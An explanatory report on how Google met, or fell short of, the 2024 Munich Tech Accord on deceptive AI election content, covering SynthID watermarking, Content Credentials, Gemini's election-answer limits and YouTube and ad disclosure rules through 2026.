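# Google and the 2024 Munich Tech Accord on Deceptive AI in Elections

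## What the signatories promised in Munich

On 16 February 2024, Google and 19 other technology companies signed a voluntary agreement to combat AI-made images, audio and video that could deceive voters in that year's elections. The Munich Security Conference published it as *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), and it is also known as the AI Elections Accord. The signatories expected more than four billion people in over 40 countries to vote that year. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, later counted 1.6 billion voters in 74 national elections across 62 countries. Some voters had already received faked audio. On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 automated phone calls used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden to tell Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer,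 a political consultant, had ordered the calls. An acquaintance made the recording for $150 with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) in which the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, fined Kramer.

The companies launched the accord at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of heads of state, diplomats and military officials. Three days earlier, a Washington Post story in Stars and Stripes (2024) had named Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok as its developers. The other first signatories included toolmakers such as Anthropic, Stability AI and ElevenLabs, platforms such as Snap and X, and a few companies less directly involved, such as the chip designer Arm. Google both makes AI tools and, through YouTube, distributes what people make with them. Seven more companies joined later, and the Munich Security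 Conference now lists 27. In the launch press release, the AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, described "an industry-side commitment against AI-generated election misinformation that erodes trust". He also gave a commercial reason, saying that digital abuse must not threaten AI's economic and scientific promise.

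There are three separate questions about Google: whether it later did what it reported, whether it did so because of the accord, and whether any election was safer as a result. The first two are hard to answer without knowing what the company had agreed to, and the accord's wording is looser than the press release's phrase "concrete steps" suggests.

### What counts as deceptive AI election content

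The signatories defined deceptive AI election content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" of two kinds. One kind deceptively fakes or alters the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders in a democratic election". The other gives voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The Biden call is clearly the first kind and arguably also the second, since it implied that people who voted in January would lose their vote in November.

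The accord's definition of deceptive AI election content excludes videos doctored with ordinary editing software, although the signatories acknowledged that such "cheapfakes" can serve the same purposes. It also excludes obvious parody, because the content must be "convincing". An invented scene of strangers stuffing a ballot box probably falls outside the definition too, because it shows no candidate or official and misleads nobody about how to vote, unless a company interpreted "key stakeholders" broadly enough to cover it.

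The accord's largest omission is written text. The Brennan Center (2024), a think tank at New York University's law school, objected that people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. Chatbots also make mistakes without being misused. In January 2024 the nonprofit AI Democracy Projects tested five models, including Google's Gemini, and found that they regularly gave inaccurate answers to questions about voting (CyberScoop, *AI companies promise to protect our elections*, 2024). The accord did not oblige Google to address these errors.

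The signatories also exempted models and demos for research, and models "primarily" for business customers, saying that these present different risks. On a plain reading, this excludes Vertex AI, the cloud platform through which Google supplies models to companies. The accord still covered large publicly accessible tools, large social and publishing platforms, and "open foundational models", which are general-purpose models that anyone can download and run. Even for these, each company would manage the risks "in line with their own policies and practices".

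### Seven goals and eight commitments

The accord opens with seven goals:

- prevention, or reasonable precautions against people generating such content;
- provenance, or attaching signals that show where a file came from;
- detection;
- "responsive protection", meaning swift and proportionate responses to incidents;
- joint evaluation of what the companies had learned;
- public awareness;
- resilience, through defensive tools and AI literacy programs.

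Eight commitments follow, and these are the actual undertakings.

| No. | What the companies undertook | Examples, none of them compulsory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Develop and implement technology against the risk: support ways to identify AI images or certify authentic content, keep investing in provenance, work toward marking realistic AI output | Classifiers (software that sorts AI-made files from others), watermarks, signed metadata |
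| 2 | Assess the models in scope for the risk of this abuse | None |
| 3 | Seek to detect such content on their own platforms, if it is meant for the public and could pass as real | Detection tools, reading other companies' markers, disclosure by uploaders, reports from the public |
| 4 | Seek to address appropriately what they detect | Published policies, labels that give context |
| 5 | Share best practices, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals after incidents | None |
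| 6 | Be transparent about how they address such content | Publishing policies, updates on provenance research |
| 7 | Continue to engage with civil society groups, academics and other experts | None, beyond "established channels or events" |
| 8 | Support public awareness and resilience | Education campaigns, tools that give context, open-source tools, help for other organizations |

The commitments only partly match the goals. No commitment provides for the joint evaluation in the fifth goal. Prevention is the first goal, yet no commitment mentions refusing a request to fake a candidate. The closest is commitment 2, under which a company studies how people might abuse its models "in furtherance of improving our controls".

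The commitments also differ in how firmly they bind. Commitment 2, on assessing models, is unqualified, but companies did not have to publish their assessments or follow a particular method, so an outsider could not tell whether they had complied. Commitment 5 firmly promises "sharing best practices" but only "exploring pathways" to share the tools and signals that would be more useful in an emergency. Commitment 6 promises "providing transparency" but makes no specific step compulsory. A company already in touch with academics could meet commitment 7 by continuing as before, and almost any education campaign would satisfy commitment 8.

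The commitments are loosest where they deal most directly with deceptive content. On marking AI output, the companies promised only to be "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate", so a company could make some progress, decide that a marker was inappropriate for a given product, and still have kept its word. Commitments 3 and 4 both begin with "seeking to". The methods of detection "might include" those in the table, and the responses "may include" policies and labels. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told Governing (2024), "Seeking is one thing, doing is another." When the Brennan Center (2025) evaluated the companies, it also separated what they had promised to do "by" or "through" some means from what their work "may include".

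Some of this hedging is fair, because no company can promise to catch every fake. The signatories wrote that no combination of watermarks, metadata and detectors could fully remove the risk. That explains the phrase "seeking to detect", but not why reading a marker already present in an uploaded file should be optional. A platform can decide to read markers whether or not its detectors work well.

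### No yardstick and no second year

The signatories set no metrics, such as the share of AI images that would carry a marker or a time limit for acting on a report. They did not commit to filing progress reports, appointed no auditor and set no penalty. The Brennan Center considered these omissions the accord's greatest weakness and asked for monthly reports, with figures for the content each company had removed, the money and staff it had assigned, and the languages its moderators spoke.

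The Santa Clara Principles, a set of transparency standards for social media companies, already offered a model for some of this. *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve*, a 2025 article in Just Security, compared them with commitment 6. The principles call for enforcement figures and the accuracy rates of automated decisions, while the accord has only general examples.

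The commitments also ran only "through 2024", with no procedure for renewal, so they did not cover Germany's federal election in February 2025. That month the conference held a roundtable on the accord's future, but by June 2026 companies were setting out separate plans for the US midterms. Bernard (2026) compared these plans one by one in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

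### One fake, two companies

If someone cloned a candidate's voice with ElevenLabs' public tool during 2024 and uploaded the clip to YouTube, the clip would meet the accord's definition of deceptive AI election content. ElevenLabs and Google, which owns YouTube, both signed the accord.

Before the clip is made, ElevenLabs must have assessed its model for this kind of abuse (commitment 2) and be working toward marking realistic output where it thinks a marker is appropriate (commitment 1). The accord does not require it to refuse the request or close the account afterwards. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported that ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the Biden recording, but this was three weeks before the accord.

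Google's obligations start when the clip is uploaded to YouTube. Under commitment 3, Google must seek to detect it. It might read ElevenLabs' marker, if there is one, rely on the uploader to disclose the use of AI, or wait for a viewer to complain. If Google finds the clip, commitment 4 requires it to seek to address it appropriately, paying attention to whether it is satire or part of a documentary. Google chooses the response under YouTube's own policies, and either a label or removal could be enough. The accord sets no deadline beyond the word "swift" in its goals.

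Commitment 5 applies to both companies. ElevenLabs could send Google a technical fingerprint of the recording so that YouTube could find copies, though the two have only promised to explore ways to do this. Under Commitment 6, they promised to explain to the public how they handle fakes in general, but they have no duty to disclose anything about this one. The last two commitments have little to do with individual clips.

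The clip could stay on YouTube without a label because ElevenLabs had not finished its marking system and Google's detection had missed the clip. Neither company would have broken a promise it made in the accord.

The accord would have been even less likely to stop the New Hampshire calls. They went by telephone through Voice Broadcasting, Life Corp. and Lingo Telecom, none of which signed the accord. Commitments 3 and 4 would therefore have had no platform to apply to, and only ElevenLabs would have had commitments to meet. Under binding law, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, but for the false caller ID number, an offense that does not depend on what the caller says. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Kramer said he would not pay the fine, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer,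 2025).

### The first objections, and the companies' case

In *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) called the accord "largely symbolic" on the day it was signed and noted that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes. They also suggested that its vague wording probably helped to win over such a varied group. X signed despite having sharply cut its moderation teams, but the image generator Midjourney did not sign.

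Bond (2024), in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, found that the accord largely described work already under way, and the Brennan Center pointed out that half the signatories had made similar promises to the White House in July 2023. Google had also begun such work before the accord. In *Working together to address AI risks and opportunities at MSC*, a post for the same conference, it announced that it had joined C2PA, the industry coalition behind a leading standard for signed metadata, a week earlier. It is therefore difficult to attribute Google's later actions to the accord just because they followed it.

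Once a company releases an open model for anyone to download, it cannot see who uses it or for what. The Brennan Center thought the commitments meant little coming from Meta and Stability AI, which both release models this way. The accord includes "open foundational models" in its scope, although Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Governing that it does not mention them. But none of the eight commitments deals with their particular risks, so the criticism largely holds.

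Other critics wanted more from the companies. Lisa Gilbert, in Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* (2024), welcomed the accord but argued that companies should hold back risky technology, "especially text-to-video", until adequate safeguards existed. OpenAI had unveiled its video generator Sora the day before the signing. CyberScoop reported in May that OpenAI was still restricting Sora to testers and that Google planned to offer its own generator, Veo, only to selected creators. The accord did not require either company to wait. Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) asked for enough human moderators to oversee and audit the automated tools, and noted that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had together dropped 17 policies in the year to November 2023, including some on election misinformation.

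Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, answered that no single company, government or civil society organization could deal with the problem alone, and that AI content moves quickly from one platform to the next. Brad Smith of Microsoft added in *Meeting the moment* (2024) that it would not be proper for technology companies to protect elections by themselves, since nobody had elected them. Bruegel, an economics think tank, defended the form of the agreement. Its *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024) calls the criticisms "valid, but also beside the point" because nobody had a complete solution and there was no time to put binding global rules in place before the elections.

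These are good arguments for acting together and voluntarily, but they are weaker as a defense of the wording. Companies can volunteer to publish quarterly figures as easily as they can volunteer to "seek", and a shared minimum would still have let each of them keep stricter policies. Microsoft went further than the accord on the day it signed, pledging to remove and ban this type of content from LinkedIn and its gaming network.

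## Google's controls on what its AI tools produce

As a maker of AI tools, Google agreed under commitments 1 and 2 to work toward marking realistic output and to assess how people might abuse its models. It also stopped its tools from answering some election requests, which was not among the accord's commitments. Most of these measures were in place or planned before the accord was announced on 16 February 2024.

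| Date | What Google did | Does the accord's definition cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 August 2023 | Launched SynthID, a hidden watermark for AI images, for some cloud customers | Images yes, but the accord exempts business platforms |
| December 2023 | Announced limits on election questions to its chatbot and AI search | No, because the answers are text |
| 1 February 2024 | Put SynthID on all consumer images from its Imagen 2 model and filtered out named people | Yes |
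| 8 February 2024 | Joined C2PA | Yes |
| 16 February 2024 | Signed the accord | |
| March 2024 | Began limiting election answers in its chatbot, Gemini | No |
| 14 May 2024 | Extended SynthID to video and text | Video only |
| By 3 June 2024 | Began limiting election answers in AI Overviews, the summaries above search results | No |
| August 2024 | Extended the limits to Gems (custom versions of Gemini) and Gemini's image generator | Images only |
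| September 2024 | Announced that Search would show C2PA data | Yes |

Google helped develop the accord, so although it joined C2PA before the signing, it may have timed that move for Munich. It is much less likely to have done so with its watermark, which it launched the previous August.

### How SynthID works

Gowal and Kohli (2023), in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, introduced the watermark as a slight change to an image's pixels that people cannot see but matching software can detect. Two years later, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explained the method in more detail:

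1. An image generator finishes a picture. SynthID plays no part in this step, so Google can use one watermark for all its generators.
2. An encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns the picture into a nearly identical copy containing the mark. The mark can also carry a short hidden message, called a payload, that distinguishes one model or company from another.
3. People share the picture, and may crop, resize or compress it along the way.
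4. A decoder, another neural network, computes a score for whatever copy someone submits. It needs neither the original picture nor the prompt. A score above a set threshold counts as a detection.

Google trains the encoder $f$ and the decoder $g$ together, looking for the pair that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

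Here $x$ is a picture, $\tau$ is a random everyday edit and $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalizes missing a mark after an edit, and the second penalizes finding a mark where there is none. The condition keeps the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked copy below a limit $\epsilon$. A higher limit would make the mark more likely to survive edits but easier to see.

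The formula averages over everyday edits, whereas someone trying to fool voters would look for the edit that most damages the watermark. Gowal and colleagues write that training against this worst case "remains largely unsolved", so they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. When they set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, it missed fewer marks than the rival methods they tried. However, they ran this comparison on SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, not on the version in Google's own products.

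Some outside results are less favorable. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a paper on detecting faked faces, cites one study in which basic alterations weakened SynthID's signal and another in which an attack removed similar watermarks without spoiling the picture.

### From images to audio, video and text

By December 2023 the SynthID beta also covered audio. Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, on 1 February 2024, according to Android Authority's *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (2024). Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* said that SynthID would mark every image that the company's consumer products made with Imagen 2. Google was therefore already marking these images two weeks before it promised in the accord to work toward doing so.

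The main extension of SynthID after the signing was to video from Veo and text from Gemini, which Google DeepMind announced on 14 May 2024 in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). Video falls within the accord's definition, so the accord may have led to this step. However, Gowal and Kohli had already named audio, video and text as possible next uses in August 2023.

Google marks text while it is being generated, because text has no pixels to alter. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and SynthID adds hidden information during this process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Expands Synthetic Content Watermarking Tool to AI-Generated Text*. Marking text went beyond what Google had promised in the accord.

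IT Brief New Zealand reported that by May 2026 Google had used SynthID to mark more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. These totals do not indicate how often anyone checked for a mark, or whether a check ever exposed an election fake.

### Content Credentials

Under C2PA's standard, Content Credentials, software or a camera attaches a record to the file listing where the content came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. A digital signature makes later tampering with the record evident. Any company can build software that reads the standard, and the record holds much more information than a watermark. But the record is stored separately from the pixels, and Gowal and colleagues note that metadata often disappears by accident and is trivial to remove. Watermarks and Content Credentials therefore complement each other.

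C2PA (2024) announced on 8 February that Google had joined its steering committee. Over the following months, Google helped write version 2.1 of the standard, which has stricter checks against tampering. In September, Richardson (2024) said in *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* that Google Search would soon show whether an image's credentials recorded the use of AI. Google's advertising systems were also starting to use the data.

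These plans were about reading credentials, and Google was slower to attach them to its own output. In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner asked the company how it was attaching credentials and other signals to that output. In reply, Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, described SynthID and Google's C2PA membership but named no Google generator that attached credentials. Isakowitz did not answer Warner's question about whether Google's license terms required companies building on its models to mark their output.

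### One Gemini image on another website

Suppose that in October 2024 someone used Gemini to make a realistic picture of a long line outside a town hall, and someone else posted it on another company's website with a caption saying that voters were waiting six hours.

The file would probably still carry the SynthID mark. Gowal and Kohli reported that the mark survives filters, color changes and the compression common in JPEG files, though not every extreme manipulation. The file would probably never have had Content Credentials. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced them only in November 2025, for images from Nano Banana Pro, a newer Google model. If the file had carried credentials, the website might have stripped them on upload.

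In 2024 a person who came across the picture in Google Search or Chrome could open "About this image" to see whether Google's AI might have made it. Checking was harder for the website itself. Google kept its dedicated detector largely internal until 2025, when it gave access to journalists and early testers, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). This was a serious weakness while the accord was in force, because Commitment 3 suggests that platforms read one another's markers, and a rival platform could not routinely scan its uploads for a mark that only Google's software could read.

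By late 2026, checking for Google's watermark is much easier. Since November 2025, anyone can upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. Google later added audio and video, and in May 2026 it brought the check to Search, with Chrome to follow. It also offers select partners a detection service they can build into their own software, Search Engine Journal reported. OpenAI has also adopted the watermark, SynthID, for its images.

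A negative result still proves little, because a picture from a generator that does not use SynthID has no SynthID mark to find. Google also warns on its help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, that very simple pictures and small edits may give unclear results. In this example, even a positive result would not show whether the caption is true.

### Limits on election questions

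Before the accord existed, Google announced that from early 2024 it would restrict the election questions that Bard and its experimental AI search would answer (*How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections*, 2023). The caution was reasonable, since participants in the AI Democracy Projects' test the following month rated more than half of the chatbots' answers inaccurate, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS.

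Field's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* reports that the limits were in place in the United States and India by March 2024. A Google spokesperson told CNBC that the limits followed the December plan. Isakowitz's letter shows that they covered AI Overviews by 3 June. In August Google listed further products subject to the limits, including Gems, AI summaries of YouTube live chats and image generation in Gemini. Gemini offered a link to Google Search in response to many of the blocked questions.

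Refusing to say when the polls close may spare a voter a wrong answer, but it falls outside the accord's definition. Of these limits, the August one on image generation is the most likely to be an effect of the accord, because it came after the signing and covered content inside the definition. But Google described it as part of applying the December policy to more products and did not mention the accord.

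Google had also filtered out images of named people since it launched Imagen 2 in Bard, two weeks before the signing. That filter addressed the accord's central concern, deceptive fakes of candidates, more directly than any limit on questions. Later in February, Google took Gemini's image generator offline for an unrelated reason, after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Google did not list the blocked topics or say how often its tools refused requests in any of these announcements, so readers cannot judge from them how consistently the limits worked.

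### The return of election answers

Google later reversed much of this policy in stages. *AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, a US nonprofit that works on election integrity, recorded part of the change. In September 2025, the nonprofit's researchers asked AI Overviews how to register to vote and when elections would take place in six states. They collected 216 responses, so Google was evidently answering at least some of the questions it had been wary of a year earlier. Of those responses, 6.9% contained a factual error.

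The second round, in January and February 2026, used a wider set of questions about three states. The researchers collected 402 responses from AI Overviews and ChatGPT and found no factual errors. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks because both the questions and the states had changed. Google also began replacing its written election summaries with lists of links around 2 February. At least 79 of the Google responses were such lists, which contain no claims that could be wrong.

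The link-only responses were also less helpful in that their text never mentioned the state's official election website, which Google's written summaries had mentioned 55.6% of the time. But the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, and some led to state government pages. States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed and reported that the reasons it gave included making search more monetizable, though a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of why its maker made a business decision.

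In June 2026, Bernard found that Gemini and AI Mode (Google's conversational search) were answering election questions, while ordinary Search still left out AI content. Bernard attributed the omission to Google's old policy, but the States United data suggest that Google had relaxed that policy and later adopted a similar one.

Google made the change of direction official on 9 September. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced interactive election tools for Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. They would show polling places and registration deadlines from state and local governments and the nonprofit Democracy Works, and results from the Associated Press. Google was also "rolling out additional protections to limit the creation of misleading election-related images". It was therefore loosening its limits on text while tightening those on images. This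 approach happens to match the accord's priorities more closely than Google's 2024 policy did, but the accord's commitments had expired almost two years before.

### How accurate the answers were in 2026

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in mid-June for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, for 400 responses per model. Analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an accurate and complete answer 84% of the time in English, second to GPT-5.5 at 89%. Gemini's score fell by more than 20 points in Spanish. When a question contained a false or misleading claim, Gemini usually rejected the claim but hedged 18% of the time.

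The researchers queried Gemini through a developer interface, with web search switched on, so the consumer app may behave differently. They asked each question only once and chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where mistakes are more likely.

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, reported a much worse result in May. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs and collected 12,542 responses. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, 90% of the answers about the midterms had a material flaw. That figure combines all four chatbots and counts partisan slant and foreign state-controlled sources as well as factual errors. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained an error, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. Google did not comment on the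 story.

Forum AI found an error rate of 25% for Gemini across all topics, compared with 9% for ChatGPT, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Some of the grades may be wrong, because the graders were AI models that agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The questions also covered much more than voting procedures. For someone who wants to know how to vote, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figures are a better guide, but the institute still found about one in six English answers inaccurate, outdated or incomplete.

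### What Google disclosed about testing its models

Commitment 2 covers model testing, which Google described only in general terms before and after it signed the accord. In December 2023 it said it had tested its generative products for risks ranging from cybersecurity to misinformation. When it launched Imagen 2 in Bard, it reported "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming", which means attacking its own model to find weaknesses.

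In his letter, Isakowitz also described a new method, AI-assisted red teaming, in which Google trains AI agents to compete against each other to get better at finding weaknesses. Google drew on feedback from thousands of internal safety specialists and independent experts as well. Isakowitz gave no election-specific results, such as how many times testers had tried to make a fake candidate or how often they had succeeded, and he named no safeguard that Google had changed because of a test.

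Google's threat analysts came closest to a public finding on misuse in August 2024, when they reported that the hostile groups that used AI mostly did so to work faster or on a larger scale, and that influence operations had not changed dramatically since earlier elections. This was useful information about attackers, but it does not show whether Google's generators would produce a convincing fake on request.

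Google still said little about these controls in 2026. Bernard noted that Google's elections page did not discuss safeguards against making deceptive content with Gemini, Nano Banana or Veo, and Richardson's September post did not explain what the new image protections would block. Anthropic, by contrast, described in some detail how it had tested whether its models would comply with legitimate and illegitimate election requests.

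## Google's rules for AI content on YouTube and in election ads

Google's controls on Gemini and Veo cannot stop someone from making a fake with another company's tool and uploading it to YouTube. Commitments 3 and 4, on detecting and addressing deceptive content, cover this case. In 2024 Google relied mainly on two disclosure rules it had announced before signing the accord, one for election advertisers and one for people who upload videos to YouTube.

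### The election ad rule

Google announced its rule on AI in election ads on 6 September 2023, according to Axios' *Google to require disclosure for AI in election ads* (2023). The rule took effect in mid-November, three months before the accord was signed, in countries where Google verifies election advertisers. Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) requires these advertisers to prominently disclose synthetic image, video or audio content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". Google gave two examples: an ad that makes a person appear to say or do something they did not, and an ad that alters footage of a real event or realistically shows an event that never happened.

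Campaigns do not have to disclose edits that make no difference to an ad's claims, such as cropping a photograph, correcting its colors or removing red eye. They can also change a background without disclosing it, as long as the change does not create a realistic depiction of an actual event.

The rule is broader than the accord in one respect, because it clearly covers invented scenes such as strangers stuffing a ballot box. But it applies only to what Google counts as an election ad. In the United States, Google's *Political content* policy, as it stood in 2026, limits these to ads about federal, state or territory-level candidates, officeholders, parties and ballot measures. The list leaves out mayors and other local candidates, who can also be targets of deepfakes. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) mentions a mayoral candidate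 in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake ad for losing.

SHOOTonline, an advertising trade publication, reported that the rule covers YouTube and the outside websites in Google's ad network. It also quoted Senator Amy Klobuchar, who was sponsoring a bill to require disclaimers on deceptive AI political ads. She called the rule a step in the right direction but said that "we can't solely rely on voluntary commitments".

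Isakowitz told Senator Warner that Google uses machine-learning classifiers and human reviewers to check compliance, but did not say how many undisclosed fakes they had caught. Under the 2026 policy, Google warns an advertiser at least seven days before suspending its account. A campaign that breaks the rule in the last week of a race could therefore keep its account until after the vote, even if Google rejects the ad.

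The main change after the signing came on 1 July 2024, when Google began requiring advertisers to declare synthetic content by ticking a box marked "Altered or synthetic content" in their campaign settings. According to Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024), Google then writes the disclosure itself for feeds and Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) on phones, and for in-stream ads, which play within other videos, on phones, computers and televisions. For every other format, the advertiser must tick the box and add its own wording, such as "This audio was computer generated."

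The checkbox probably made disclosures easier to recognize, because Google now controlled the appearance of many of them. It did not help detect undisclosed fakes. If an advertiser leaves the box unchecked, Google has no declaration to base a disclosure on.

Google kept this arrangement in 2026. In *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026), Google introduced a general AI label setting for ads, partly because of new laws in the European Union, India and New York, but told election advertisers to keep using the older checkbox. Google also began adding disclosures automatically to ads made with its own AI tools, but it still relies on advertisers to declare the use of AI in ads made elsewhere. The election rule now covers little in the European Union because Google bars most political advertising there.

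### The disclosure rule for YouTube creators

YouTube said in November 2023, in *Our approach to responsible AI innovation*, that it would start telling viewers when content was synthetic. It launched the tool for this on 18 March 2024, a month after the accord was signed. Under YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* (2024), creators must disclose content made with altered or synthetic media if a viewer could easily mistake it for a real person, place or event. They do not have to disclose animation, clearly unrealistic scenes, special effects or the use of AI for production tasks such as outlining a video.

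In 2024, YouTube put the label for most videos only in the expanded description, which viewers have to click to open. For videos about health, news, elections or finance, it also put a more prominent label on the video itself. Isakowitz's only explanation was that these topics are "more sensitive". The choice makes sense, because someone who watches a candidate's faked confession without opening the description would otherwise see no warning.

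A label does not take a video down, and YouTube says it does not limit the video's audience or earnings. YouTube's other policies ban some content however it was made, and Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* gives the example of content that misleads people about voting requirements or dates. YouTube is therefore stricter about false voting information than about faked videos of candidates, which may stay on the site with a label unless they break another rule or the person depicted succeeds in having them removed.

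### Removing a fake likeness

People can ask YouTube to remove AI content that simulates their face or voice. YouTube announced in November 2023 that it would take these requests through its existing privacy complaint process. NPR's *YouTube will label AI-generated videos that look real* (2023) reported that there might be "a higher bar" for removing videos of public officials and other well-known people.

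By June 2024 the process was running. Isakowitz wrote that a video must contain a realistic synthetic version of the person to qualify. YouTube then considers whether viewers can uniquely identify the person, whether the video is parody or satire or has other public interest value, and whether it shows a public figure in "sensitive behavior" such as crime, violence or endorsement of a product or political candidate. The last factor presumably counts in favor of removal, which would make the higher bar of 2023 easier to meet for the most damaging fakes.

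Isakowitz did not say how much weight each factor carries or how quickly YouTube decides. Satire is likely to cause the hardest disputes. Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, cites a viral 2024 parody ad that portrayed Kamala Harris as a "diversity hire". Harris is easy to identify and the ad concerned her fitness for office, which are reasons to take a complaint seriously, but the satire factor is meant to protect political parody.

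YouTube has a separate policy against impersonation, and any viewer can report violations. It forbids using someone else's name and image to pose as that person, as well as channels that pose as existing news channels. The policy would apply to a fake campaign channel, but it is less useful against a fake clip on a channel that openly belongs to someone else.

### The weakness of self-declaration

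These rules worked best on people who did not intend to deceive anyone, because YouTube relied on uploaders to declare most AI content in 2024. At the launch in March, it deferred penalties for persistent nondisclosure. YouTube automatically added labels when creators used its own AI features, such as Dream Screen, and reserved the right to label other videos itself.

Warner asked Google what classifiers it was developing to find AI content on its platforms, and how much those classifiers depended on help from AI companies. Isakowitz referred the senator to an earlier answer, which mentions the classifiers for ads and one that recognizes output from AudioLM, a Google audio model, but none that scanned YouTube uploads in general.

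Google also takes reports of harmful content from selected government agencies and nonprofits through its Priority Flagger program. It reviews these reports sooner than others but applies the same standards. Before the 2024 European elections, Google enrolled NASK, a Polish state research institute, along with a Slovak government agency and a Lithuanian nonprofit.

Gueorguieva and colleagues ran AI detectors on text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates in US elections between 2023 and 2025, starting from a list of 12,977 names. Detectable AI content rose significantly over the period, and the campaigns that used it frequently did not disclose it. Much of this nondisclosure was probably legal, since most state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content. Detectors make mistakes, and the study did not cover YouTube or Google's ads. Still, the results cast doubt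 on any system that relies on campaigns to disclose their own use of AI.

Early in the 2026 campaign, The Texas Tribune (2026) found that one AI-generated campaign video in the Texas primaries carried YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label, while Senator John Cornyn posted a fake video of a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" with no disclosure. Google's Gemini was among the tools that estimated a 99% probability that the Hunt video was AI-generated.

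### Automatic labels and likeness detection

YouTube announced on 27 May 2026 that it would label videos itself when its systems detected "significant photorealistic AI use" that the creator had not declared, Quartz (2026) reported. Creators still have to disclose such use. The change came more than two years after Google signed the accord.

YouTube also moved its label for realistic AI content, which now appears directly below a long video and on top of a Short, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. Every realistic AI video now gets a visible label, which ended the special treatment of elections and other sensitive topics. Visibility matters because faint disclosures are easy to miss. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid, who at first missed the faint small print on an AI video of Senate candidate James Talarico, told KEYT in March 2026 that people scrolling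 through X or YouTube would not notice it.

A creator who thinks YouTube has mislabeled a video can usually change the label by answering "No" to the question about AI use. Creators cannot do this if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools, if its C2PA metadata shows that AI generated it entirely, or if YouTube applied the label after a manual review. The uploader of a fake made elsewhere and stripped of its metadata may therefore still control its label, at least until someone at YouTube reviews it. Creators who persistently fail to disclose AI use now risk losing the video or their share of YouTube's advertising revenue.

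Likeness detection helps candidates find AI-generated videos of themselves, since they cannot complain about a video they have never seen. The tool searches for a participant's face in AI-generated videos, much as YouTube's Content ID system searches for copyrighted material. The participant reviews any matches and can request removal under the privacy rules. By mid-2026 YouTube had opened the tool to all eligible creators aged 18 and over, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. Candidates can use it too, according to Google's elections page. Because the tool searches for faces, it would probably miss a cloned voice played over a still picture that doesn't show the speaker, which is roughly how the fake Biden call would appear on YouTube.

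### The same clip in October 2024 and October 2026

Suppose that in October 2024 someone uses another company's AI video generator to make a realistic video of a Senate candidate admitting to taking a bribe. They upload it to YouTube from an ordinary account and do not disclose that it was made with AI.

YouTube would probably show the clip without a label, though it would have carried the prominent election label if the uploader had been honest. The candidate could file a privacy complaint, but only after staff found the clip or heard about it from a supporter. The complaint would be strong because the clip is realistic, the candidate is identifiable and bribery is a crime. But YouTube had not promised a deadline, and the election would be weeks away.

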